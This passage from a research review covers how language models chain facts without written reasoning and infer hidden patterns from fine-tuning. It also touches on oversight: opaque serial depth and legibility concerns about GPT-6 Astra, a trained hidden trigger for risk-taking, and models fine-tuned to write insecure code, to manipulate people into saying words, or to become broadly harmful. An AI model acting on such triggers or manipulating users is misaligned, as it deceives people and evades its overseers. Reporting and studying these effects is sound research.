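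They then trained DiscoLoop with the correction everywhere except at the answer position, and the two runs reached 97% and 100% on the second world. Both teams' results support the idea of passing the bridge on as an embedding, but they disagree about whether DiscoLoop, as published, learns to use that embedding. Fu and colleagues saw the first pass lose its memorized answers partway through training, whereas in Zhang and Chen's runs it kept them. Fu and colleagues did not publish their model's size or training settings for this task, and Zhang and Chen do not know which of these might explain the difference.

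### Predicting every token

Zhang and Chen also built their own looped transformers, called Baton. Between the two passes, a Baton model writes the bridge's embedding into a separate slot. Each position can read only the slots of earlier positions, so the position that gives the answer can read the bridge but cannot copy its own answer from the first pass.

They wanted to know whether such a model would still learn to combine facts if it trained as language models do. Earlier experiments of this kind, including those by Wang, Ye and Fu and their colleagues, trained models to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. In the sentence "Alice's son's wife is Carol", a language model also has to predict "wife" after "Alice's son's", although the sentence could just as well have continued with another of her son's relations.

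When trained only on answers, two of the three Baton variants, Baton-H and Baton-Q₀, reached 98 to 100% on the second world and stayed close to that level. When trained on every token, Baton-H never got above 1%, and Baton-Q₀ reached an average peak of 78% over six runs, then fell to 49% by the end of training.

Baton-H failed because it computes the bridge at the same position where it has to predict the next relation. In "Alice's son's", the model should represent Bob at that position, but training on every token rewards it for predicting "wife". When Zhang and Chen removed this one prediction from Baton-H's training, its average peak rose from zero to 93%, but it then fell to 6%.

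The decline is harder to explain. Baton-Q₀ could still recall all the single facts of the second world and identified the bridge for most questions, so it was failing at the second step. One possible cause is the randomness of the training text, since a model can lower its loss by memorizing which relation happened to follow each name. Zhang and Chen tested this by replacing the observed next tokens with probabilities that treated all entities alike. Peak accuracy rose to 93%, but accuracy still declined afterward. It stayed at 99 to 100% only when they also removed every prediction except the answer from the two-hop sentences. They don't know how the other predictions damage the second step.

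A model that has learned to combine facts can therefore lose the ability while keeping the facts. Findings from models trained only on answers may also not carry over to language models. But the models that lost the ability had only about 3.4 million weights and were trained on two kinds of sentence. Large language models also train on every token, yet many can combine at least some facts, so the decline can't be inevitable.

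Another approach is to teach a model the intermediate step explicitly. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, did this with small pretrained Qwen 2.5 models. While the model processes a question, an added module generates short thoughts in ordinary words. A second module compresses them into vectors and adds these to the representations of the words that follow. On one set of two-hop questions, the method scored 54.9%, almost the same as a chain of thought (54.8%) and far better than answering directly (33.5%). It needs training examples that spell out the intermediate steps, but people can read the thoughts, unlike the hidden states that a looped transformer passes on.

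### A two-hop question in the prompt

Allen-Zhu tested whether models can reason in two steps when the prompt contains all the facts. The model then doesn't need to store facts twice, because it can use attention to look them up in the prompt. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Some were transformers, and others replaced attention with mechanisms that need less computation.

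Each test prompt gives the birth years of three people and then says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The question is when someone in the second group was born. The prompt has only seven sentences, and picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

Almost all the models scored within 5 percentage points of that figure, including those with 8 billion weights that did not use attention. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did better, scoring about 50%, and they lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. In a one-hop version, where the prompt stated the birth years of five people and asked for one of them, the models trained on 1 trillion tokens scored at least 99% without the extra text, so they could find a stated year even though they could not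 reliably follow a link to it.

This seems to conflict with the successes described earlier, such as Claude's answer to the Dallas question and Gemini 3 Pro's results in Greenblatt's tests. One difference is that pretraining text links Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin in many places, whereas the people in Allen-Zhu's prompts have random names and the model has to work out the links as it answers.

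The models in the study also had far less training of every kind than frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. Allen-Zhu tested the study's models straight after pretraining, before any fine-tuning on questions or reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B is the same size as the largest of them but was trained on about 15 times as many tokens. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions from facts in the prompt.

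Allen-Zhu thinks the larger models fail because ordinary web text contains too few examples that require this skill. In earlier experiments, transformers with fewer than 100 million weights quickly became almost perfect at following chains of links in a prompt when such tasks were part of their training from the start, so size alone can't explain why much larger models fail. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples well before a model has trained on its first trillion tokens, because teaching the skill afterwards may take almost as much training as pretraining.

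## How many facts current models can chain without writing the steps

Experiments on small models help explain why combining facts is hard, but they don't reliably show how well the largest models now do it. The SOCRATES scores are also out of date, because later models can often answer even the hard questions whose intermediate answer is a year, including some with more than two steps.

### Chains built on numbers

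Greenblatt built the questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (January 2026) around whole numbers. Each question starts from a fact such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The next step uses that number to find something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the Union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. A further step can go from a state to its flower or number of counties, or from an award winner to their birth year or the day of the month they were born. Because some of these answers are also whole numbers, the chains can reach four hops.

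One three-hop question that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly concerns the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of lanthanum. On what day of the month was that person born? Lanthanum is element 57, Albert Camus won the 1957 prize, and Camus was born on 7 November 1913. If *a* takes an element to its atomic number, *n* takes a year to its laureate and *d* takes a person to their day of birth, then

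*d*(*n*(1900 + *a*(lanthanum))) = *d*(*n*(1957)) = *d*(Albert Camus) = 7.

Greenblatt guards against guessing at the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, so a model gains little by assuming the most likely intermediate answer. No question uses the same type of step twice, which rules out circular questions such as "Which element has the atomic number of oxygen?" The precautions seem to have worked, because Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model that should still be decent at guessing, did very badly on the two-hop questions.

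GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Two later models did much better, especially when meaningless text followed the question:

| Model | Text after the question | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | None | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | The numbers from 1 to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The numbers from 1 to 300 | 60% | 34% |

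Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Progress was also uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

Performance depends on how well a model knows the facts, as well as on how many it must chain. When Greenblatt used only facts that seemed especially well known, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%. But Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, perhaps because it is unusually good at remembering obscure award winners, which helped less on the easier set.

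Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt put 20 solved examples in the prompt, wrote the start of the model's reply, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. This unusual set-up may have lowered the model's scores. There is also a small chance that the scores are much too high, because the service that relayed the answers might sometimes have left out the model's reasoning.

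### Why meaningless text helps

The numbers from 1 to 300 are filler tokens, like the rows of dots that Brauer and colleagues used. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. For the models Greenblatt could test reliably this way, accuracy rose smoothly with more filler or more repeats.

Neither method gives the model more layers. During a forward pass, information can move only from lower layers to higher ones, however long the text is, so filler cannot lengthen the longest possible sequence of steps. It can, however, let the model do more work in parallel. Repeating the question may help for another reason. The model processes the opening words of the first copy without access to the words that follow, but it has the whole question in context when it processes the second copy.

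### Euler, uranium and the faces of a cube

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao set two test questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. One asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Greenblatt found that by the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could both answer it immediately, getting it right in all 128 attempts.

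The harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. Gemini got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts.

Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction had failed. On the harder question it failed only narrowly, because Gemini's success depended on filler and on solved examples in the prompt, which the original bet was probably not meant to allow. The cube also makes this question easier than most others like it. Greenblatt wrote a few hundred similar questions of each type, and the results show how much the last step matters:

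| Type of question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two facts, then name the element with that number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

A model can look up two facts at the same time before adding them, but it must finish the addition before it can look up the element with that number. Opus 4.5 almost certainly knows which element is number 82, yet it lost most of its accuracy when it had to use such a fact at the end of the chain. Ye and colleagues found that small models have the same difficulty with facts in the second position of a chain, though Opus 4.5 may also have too few layers left after the addition.

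### Astra and the Danube

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with reasoning switched off, Astra can do a far wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some that require it to give a number immediately. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer this setting to users, so outsiders must tell the model to answer at once and then check OpenAI's count of the reasoning tokens it used.

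In an informal test that month, a researcher did this with 24 prompts, many of them newly invented. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each gave 540 answers, with at least 20 per prompt. Neither model used any reasoning tokens, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

The most informative prompts form a series in which each version adds a step to the one before. The shortest asks about the inventor whose name Belgrade's international airport bears. How many letters are in the inventor's surname, and which element has that atomic number? The airport bears the name of Nikola Tesla, "Tesla" has five letters, and element 5 is boron. The longer versions have the same answer but identify Belgrade less directly:

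| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra can surely name Ulm as Einstein's birthplace, so the last drop probably comes from having to use one more fact. The difference between 70% and 62% is small enough to be chance. The 20% is also hard to interpret, because most surnames have four to ten letters, which leaves only a few plausible elements to guess from.

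An extra step did not always lower accuracy. Another prompt asked for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. The grain is rice, and the physicist is Richard Feynman. Astra answered correctly every time, and Sol never did. Astra was still right every time when the prompt replaced the word "sake" with a description of it as the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on a white field.

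From a few hand-picked questions, the researcher roughly estimated that Astra can manage four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Asking one question 50 times gives a good measure of performance on that question but little information about five-hop questions in general, and a model may skip some of the intended steps. Astra's advantage over Sol is much more certain than the number of hops. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for models released since then.

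### How many minutes of work a model can do silently

Counting hops works only for questions made of separate facts. To compare models across many kinds of task, researchers estimate how long each task would take a person. A model's no-chain-of-thought time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated this horizon for mathematics, using Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical participant in a school competition would need for each problem.

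Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, summarize a much broader study called *Think Fast*. They and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They had measured human times for some tasks, ran small trials for others and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. For each model, they then fitted a curve that relates its success rate *p* to the human time *t*:

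*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*a* · log *t* + *b*))).

The fitted number *a* is negative because models do worse on tasks that take people longer. The horizon is the time *t* at which *p* is 50%, so log *t* = −*b* ÷ *a*.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon had doubled roughly once a year, and Ward and colleagues projected that it would reach about 7 minutes in 2028 and 25 in 2030. They acknowledge that some benchmark questions test plain recall, so the horizon is an imperfect measure of reasoning.

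Astra appears to have reached the projected level for 2030 several years early. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but this depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail much longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the new test, so there were too few hard tasks to show where its success would fall to half. A curve fitted only to the real short-answer results gave 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Adding only one imaginary benchmark would have given more than an hour, while leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's success hardly varied gave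 about 9 minutes.

The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also very uncertain, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour. The scores on the individual benchmarks are better evidence of a jump, because they don't depend on imaginary tasks. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37. It scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 92% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 28%. Using 500 counting tokens as filler still raised Astra's mathematics score by about 12 percentage points.

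The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a separate estimate using only competition mathematics. OpenAI reports that AISI's estimates were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

Astra usually got the longest Danube question wrong, although someone who knew the facts could work through it in a couple of minutes. Its half-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that it can combine any facts a person could combine in that time. People can get through a long chain of simple lookups quickly because they can take as many steps as they need, but a model that must answer immediately is limited in how many steps it can take in sequence.

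### Following links in the prompt

The n-hop lookup benchmark appears to give the model all the links in the prompt. If so, it tests whether a model can follow a chain when it doesn't need to retrieve facts from its weights. Astra made no errors on it, even with ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63%, but that wouldn't show that Astra has overcome this limit.

Greenblatt tested this difference by giving Claude Opus 4.5 a complete table for each step, such as a list of the physics laureates for every year, so the model only had to match entries. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. From memory, it did worse than Opus 4, which correctly answered only 31% of two-hop questions and 7% of three-hop questions.

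Opus 4.5's main difficulty is therefore using each result to retrieve the next fact from its weights, not following a chain of links. The results with tables also show how much more capable frontier models are than the models Allen-Zhu trained.

### What might explain the jump

The simplest explanation for Astra's scores is contamination, meaning that its training data included the test questions or close copies. AISI warned that its estimate might be too high for this reason. But contamination is a poor explanation for Astra's results on the newly invented questions. A page connecting Belgrade's airport to boron through the letters in Tesla's name is very unlikely to exist, yet Astra answered that question correctly 20 times out of 20.

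Another possible explanation is a change in the network's design. The Information first reported that part of Astra is a looped transformer, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*. OpenAI has not published the design. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a response on X from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the computation graph depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This depth is the number of operations in the longest sequence that must happen one after another.

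That sentence doesn't show whether Astra has loops, because a network without loops could be just as deep if it had more layers. But Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies that it uses some. Anything more precise is a guess, including the estimate in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* of three or four loops.

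Researchers care about depth because it limits how much a model can do in sequence without writing. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit by the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Even a modest increase in depth might matter a great deal, since the horizon doubled for each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers in the *Think Fast* experiments on open models. If that held for Astra, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, compared with the nearly ninefold difference between Sol and Astra in AISI's test. But the open models also differed in ways other than depth, nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep Sol is, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones.

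Looping could help a model chain facts beyond the effect of added depth, because a second pass gives the model another chance to use facts stored in its early layers. This seems to be how looping helped the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained. The pattern of Astra's gains fits this explanation, but no one has tested it on Astra.

OpenAI's own explanation is better training. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that improved pretraining has made the company's models much smarter even when they write no reasoning, and the essay does not mention looping. According to the system card, architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, but answering without a chain of thought is a separate ability.

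Better pretraining is a plausible cause, since two-hop scores had already risen from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. But it is an incomplete explanation, because even a well-trained model has to retrieve several facts in order within one forward pass. Pretraining might make that easier by teaching a model more facts in a form it can use as a second step. Better pretraining and loops could also both contribute, if better training taught Astra to use its loops well. OpenAI could separate the two causes by running the invented questions on two versions of the model trained on the same data, one with loops and one without.

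## How a model infers a hidden pattern from many training examples

A model can learn something that no document states from thousands of examples that each reveal very little, rather than by combining two stated facts as it does to answer a two-hop question. For example, a fine-tuned model can work out that "City 50337" is Paris. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model generalizes from many observations. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and in most cases also GPT-4, on tasks that each hid something different, such as a city's location, a coin's bias or a function's definition.

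### Finding Paris from distances

Each model learned about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos at the same time, but the training data referred to them only as "City" followed by a random five-digit number. One example gives the distance between City 50337 and Santiago as 11,800 kilometres. Another places City 50337 north of Kinshasa. The researchers compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, all at least 2,000 kilometres away, because a short distance would nearly reveal the answer. They also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance so that the model could not match it to a figure from pretraining.

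The researchers did give the model a large hint by telling it, in an instruction with every example, that a GPS company had assigned these numbers to real cities. The model therefore only had to work out which city a number stood for, not that the numbers stood for cities.

After one pass through about 25,000 examples, ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 predicted the distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres. When asked which city a number stood for, they named it correctly 56% of the time. They could also pick out a local dish, such as boeuf bourguignon for City 50337. When the four wrong choices came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

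Paris is so famous that a model might name it for any unknown city. The researchers therefore used a baseline of how often the models gave each name across questions about all five hidden cities. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the original model's score. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines.

A city's fame still affected the results. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, so the researchers used only famous cities in the main experiment. Its distance predictions were also worse for cities within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one, probably because it had never trained on such short distances. GPT-4 was better at identifying the cities, and its average error on faraway cities was about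 180 kilometres.

### Why predicting distances can reveal the city

Suppose the training data gives just three distances from an unnamed place. The table compares them with the distances from three real cities, in kilometres rounded to the nearest hundred:

| Distance to | Unnamed place | Paris | Madrid | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5,800 | 5,800 | 5,800 | 6,900 |
| Tokyo | 9,700 | 9,700 | 10,800 | 9,900 |
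| Nairobi | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,200 | 5,400 |

The distance to New York fits Madrid as well as Paris, but only Paris fits all three.

During training, the model has to predict each distance from the name of the known city and from *r*, the hidden state it forms when it reads the name of the unnamed place. The loss for the three examples is

loss(*r*) = −log *p*(5,800 | New York, *r*) − log *p*(9,700 | Tokyo, *r*) − log *p*(6,500 | Nairobi, *r*).

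The same *r* appears in all three terms. Suppose the model gives the correct distance a probability of 20% if *r* represents a city at that distance, and 1% if it doesn't. With natural logarithms, the loss is then 4.8 if *r* represents Paris, 10.8 if it represents Madrid and 13.8 if it represents Rome. Training lowers the loss, so it tends to make *r* represent Paris.

This calculation doesn't reward the model for naming the city, but the model already connects its representation of Paris with France, French food and the word "Paris". If training makes the later layers treat *r* as they treat Paris, the model can use those connections to answer questions that have nothing to do with distance.

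The model could also lower the loss by memorizing the three distances separately, but a memorized distance to Tokyo doesn't help it predict the distance to Nairobi. In the real experiment, the model saw each example only once, so a memorized distance could help only with other versions of the same question, while a better estimate of the place's location helped with every later example about it. Each update changes the weights slightly in a direction that improves the current predictions, so the model doesn't have to jump from one city to another, as in the table. Over thousands of examples, changes that help with all of them add up, while changes that help with only one tend to cancel out.

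In the comments on a post about the work by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, Steven Byrnes gives a similar explanation, using a function *f* that subtracts 176. Before fine-tuning, the model's early layers can already recognize the name *f*, and its later layers can already work with the idea of subtracting 176 if something activates it. Fine-tuning only has to connect the two, which it does a little with each update. By this account, the ability to put the function into words comes entirely from pretraining, and Byrnes doubts that the process should be called reasoning. One of the study's researchers replied that the models were much more reliable at predicting outputs than at describing what they had learned, so learning to predict a function's outputs does not guarantee being able to describe it.

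### Functions, coins and variables

In the function task, Treutlein and colleagues gave 19 simple functions random six-letter names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 96,000 short programs. A typical program applied one function to one whole number and printed the result. For eleven of the functions, the training data included only programs of this kind. For the other eight, it also included programs that combined functions or added a number to the output.

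The model could then write correct definitions of many of the functions, at least some of the time. It defined *x* − 1 correctly in about 65% of attempts but essentially never did so for *x* + 5, often giving *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. The researchers don't know why the results for two such similar functions differed so much. In a separate run with larger numbers, the model could define *x* + 883. Pretraining text probably contains few examples of that function, but any model that can discuss adding 883 must have some way to represent it.

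The model could also work backwards from an output to the input, although every training example went from input to output. The reversal curse suggests that this would fail. The researchers think it worked because the model had learned to invert simple functions in pretraining, and this fits Byrnes's account well. But the model could hardly combine two functions it had seen only separately. When it had to apply one to the result of the other, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

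After a reader asked, one of the researchers checked whether a model's predictions agreed with its definitions. For the function 1.75*x*, one copy of the model predicted 82% of outputs correctly on inputs outside its training range, yet it defined the function as 2*x*, 3.5*x* or 15.72*x*. Across all copies and functions, the correlation between correct predictions and correct definitions was only about 0.16. If training connected each name to one existing idea, the model should get both right or both wrong far more often. At least for some functions, the model seems to learn a way to calculate outputs that it can't fully put into words.

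The coin task tests how many examples a model can combine. Each example gives the result of flipping one of four coins. Two coins are fair, one favours heads and one favours tails. In half of the training runs, the biased coins land on their favoured side 70% of the time, and in the other half, 80%. Telling these two cases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

When the researchers asked whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%, every model preferred 80%. But the models trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models from this difference alone. All the models had learned exaggerated biases, predicting the favoured side of an 80% coin more than 90% of the time. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell which side a biased coin favoured, but only GPT-4 could tell biased coins from fair ones.

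In the variable task, eight variables each have the value 0 or 1, and each example states only whether a sum of four to six of them is odd or even. A model has to find values that satisfy many such statements at once. The researchers chose the variables in each sum at random and allowed repeats. Two copies of the same variable add up to an even number, so they don't affect whether the sum is odd or even. By a rough count, about 6% of the examples reduce to a single variable and so reveal its value. This makes the task easier than it looks, but the model still has to recognize those examples. After 32,000 examples, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two Llama 3 models also beat the baseline.

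In all these tasks, the model can attach what it learns to a name, such as "City 50337". Treutlein and colleagues therefore designed a task without names. In each training run they picked two of five functions, for example *x* − 1 and 3*x*. Each example contained three inputs and outputs from one of the two, with no sign that there was a second function. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. It did poorly, though better than the baseline, when it had to select the two functions from a list of five. A name therefore isn't strictly necessary, but the model may have attached what it learned to the format of the examples instead.

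### The same examples in a prompt

The researchers also gave an ordinary GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and asked it the same questions, without letting it write out any reasoning. It did worse on average than the fine-tuned models in all five tasks, and it essentially failed on locations, coins and variables. Going from 10 to 200 examples made little or no difference.

The fine-tuned model probably learned the city during training, rather than memorizing thousands of distances and working out the city only when someone asked. GPT-3.5 couldn't work it out even with the distances in its prompt, so it is unlikely to have done so with distances it first had to recall.

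The comparison is weaker evidence about whether training is a better way to find patterns in general. The fine-tuned models had about 5,000 examples of each hidden city, while the prompted models had at most 200, and the researchers made no special effort to get good results from prompts. A current model that could write out its reasoning could probably locate a city from a few distances with little trouble.

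### What fine-tuning adds to the network

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked inside Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to see what fine-tuning changes. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. They applied it to a single layer and recorded what the added weights contributed to that layer's output at 40 positions. Half of the positions were in a training example, and half were in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 contributions almost all lay along a single direction. To a good approximation, then, fine-tuning had done no more than add one constant vector *v*:

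new output = original output + *v*.

To check that such a vector was enough, the researchers trained one directly, without changing any of the model's weights. Researchers call this a steering vector because it steers the model toward a concept. It worked as well as LoRA or better on three tasks: hidden locations, hidden functions, and learning to always choose the risky option or always choose the safe one. For a model trained to make safe choices, the logit lens linked the vector to words such as "cautious" and "lowering", and to words for "reduce" in several other languages.

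For locations and functions, Wang and colleagues added the vector only where the invented name appeared. In these tasks, it acts much like the missing connection that Byrnes describes, since it makes the later layers process the name as they would a familiar place or function. The learned vectors differed from one training run to the next, and they pointed in very different directions from the vector the researchers expected, which was the difference between the hidden state for "London" and the hidden state for the invented name. That expected vector also works in early layers. Later layers can apparently produce the same answers from many different states, so in the example with three distances, *r* would not have to end up near the model's usual representation of Paris.

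The account has limits even for these tasks. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned every layer instead of one, the model learned the training examples for locations and functions but could hardly answer other questions about them, probably because training every layer made memorizing too easy. In a fourth task, the model learned almost perfectly to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had such a trigger. Neither LoRA nor a single vector produced the ability to report the trigger, so the experiment can't show whether a vector could explain that ability.

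If fine-tuning mostly connects new material to existing representations, it should work better when the model already represents the pattern well. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* supports this with experiments on a made-up novel in which every place has an animal as its emblem. All European places have the crab and all Asian places have the zebra, but no training example mentions continents. After learning that Paris has the crab, a model should give Munich the crab as well.

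The researchers built 70 such puzzles from different kinds of fact and gave them to eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Success on new cases correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how accurately a linear classifier could read the underlying fact, such as the continent, from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model could recall the facts, how common their subjects were in pretraining text and how large each puzzle was. The mistakes also fit the explanation, because when a model chose the wrong emblem, its choice matched the classifier's reading of the hidden state more often than it matched the model's own answer to the original question.

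### Habits that a model can describe

The hidden pattern can also be in the model's own behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models can describe habits they learned from examples, even when no document describes those habits. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the experiments with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*.

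In one, a model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller but certain one. In another, a model learned to write computer code with security flaws. The third was a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get the other person to say a particular word without saying it first or revealing its aim. Bozoukov and colleagues then asked the models about themselves, for example "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the habit:

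| Trained habit | LoRA in every layer | Minimal LoRA in one layer | One trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking financial risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting people to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting people to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

A single vector was again nearly enough. The vectors for taking risks and for writing insecure code had almost nothing in common. Adding one vector when asking about the other habit gave scores of only 10 to 22%, so the models had evidently not learned a general ability to observe themselves.

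A vector that steers a model toward risk makes it choose risky bets. It may also make "risk" a more likely answer to the question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" That answer would be true, but the model could give it without any knowledge of its own choices. The Make Me Say results are harder to explain this way, because some of the questions ask for a definition of the secret word or a film title that contains it. But a vector that activates the model's representation of the word might be enough to produce these answers too.

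*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-knowledge more strictly by asking models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would give in to pushback or misuse a tool. The predictions were almost unrelated to what the models did, with a correlation of 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models seemed to rely on general knowledge about AI systems.

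These results concern a model's ordinary behaviour, not a pattern that researchers have just trained into it, so they don't contradict the experiments with trained habits. Strong, recent training may affect a model's self-descriptions even when its ordinary tendencies do not. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that makes models broadly harmful, then on data that reverses the effect. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the first stage than before it or after the second. Self-ratings can therefore follow a trained change in both directions, though a model that has become generally harmful might also give darker answers to any question.

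### From scattered details to a persona

Harmful behaviour of this kind is one example of a wider effect, in which training on a narrow set of examples changes how a model behaves everywhere. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes a study in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act as if it were from the 19th century in general. They also trained a model on biographical details that were each harmless but together fit Adolf Hitler, and the model took on his persona.

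The loss may explain these cases in much the same way as it explains City 50337. A model can learn each old bird name separately, or it can become more likely to write like someone from the 19th century, which makes all the old names more probable at once. If pretraining has already taught it how people of that period wrote and thought, it will adopt the rest of the persona along with the names. Likewise, one person accounts for all the biographical details, although none of them names him.

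Terry tested whether the same thing happens with a looser pattern. One copy of Qwen2.5-32B learned from 99 examples to name a team from the American South as its favourite. Another learned from 98 examples to name one from a coastal state. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, and asked both to rate their support for nine political causes and parties from 0 to 9.

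Both copies changed, but in much the same way. They supported gun rights, usually a conservative position, and abortion, usually a liberal one, more than the original model did. Terry suggests that training may have made them less coherent. When Terry asked one of them to explain its answer on abortion, it replied with a sentence about tacos. Terry also suggests that they may simply have learned to express opinions, since the original model mostly declined to give any.

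This is one small experiment, so it is weak evidence that models can't infer political views from harmless preferences. The model probably failed because the examples don't point to any one kind of person. Many fans of Southern teams are liberal, and nobody has 99 favourite teams. The details in Hitler's biography, by contrast, fit him far better than anyone else.

How far a persona spreads may be fairly predictable once training has established it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models showed a persona in the domain they had trained on and in other domains. When plotted on a scale that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100, the results for different training settings fell close to a straight line, and much the same line held for Qwen and Llama models of various sizes. A lower learning rate or shorter training reduced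 the spread mainly because the model learned the persona less well. But when only the later layers were trained on unsafe behaviour, the model still learned the behaviour in the training domain and showed less of it elsewhere.

### How far pretraining resembles these experiments

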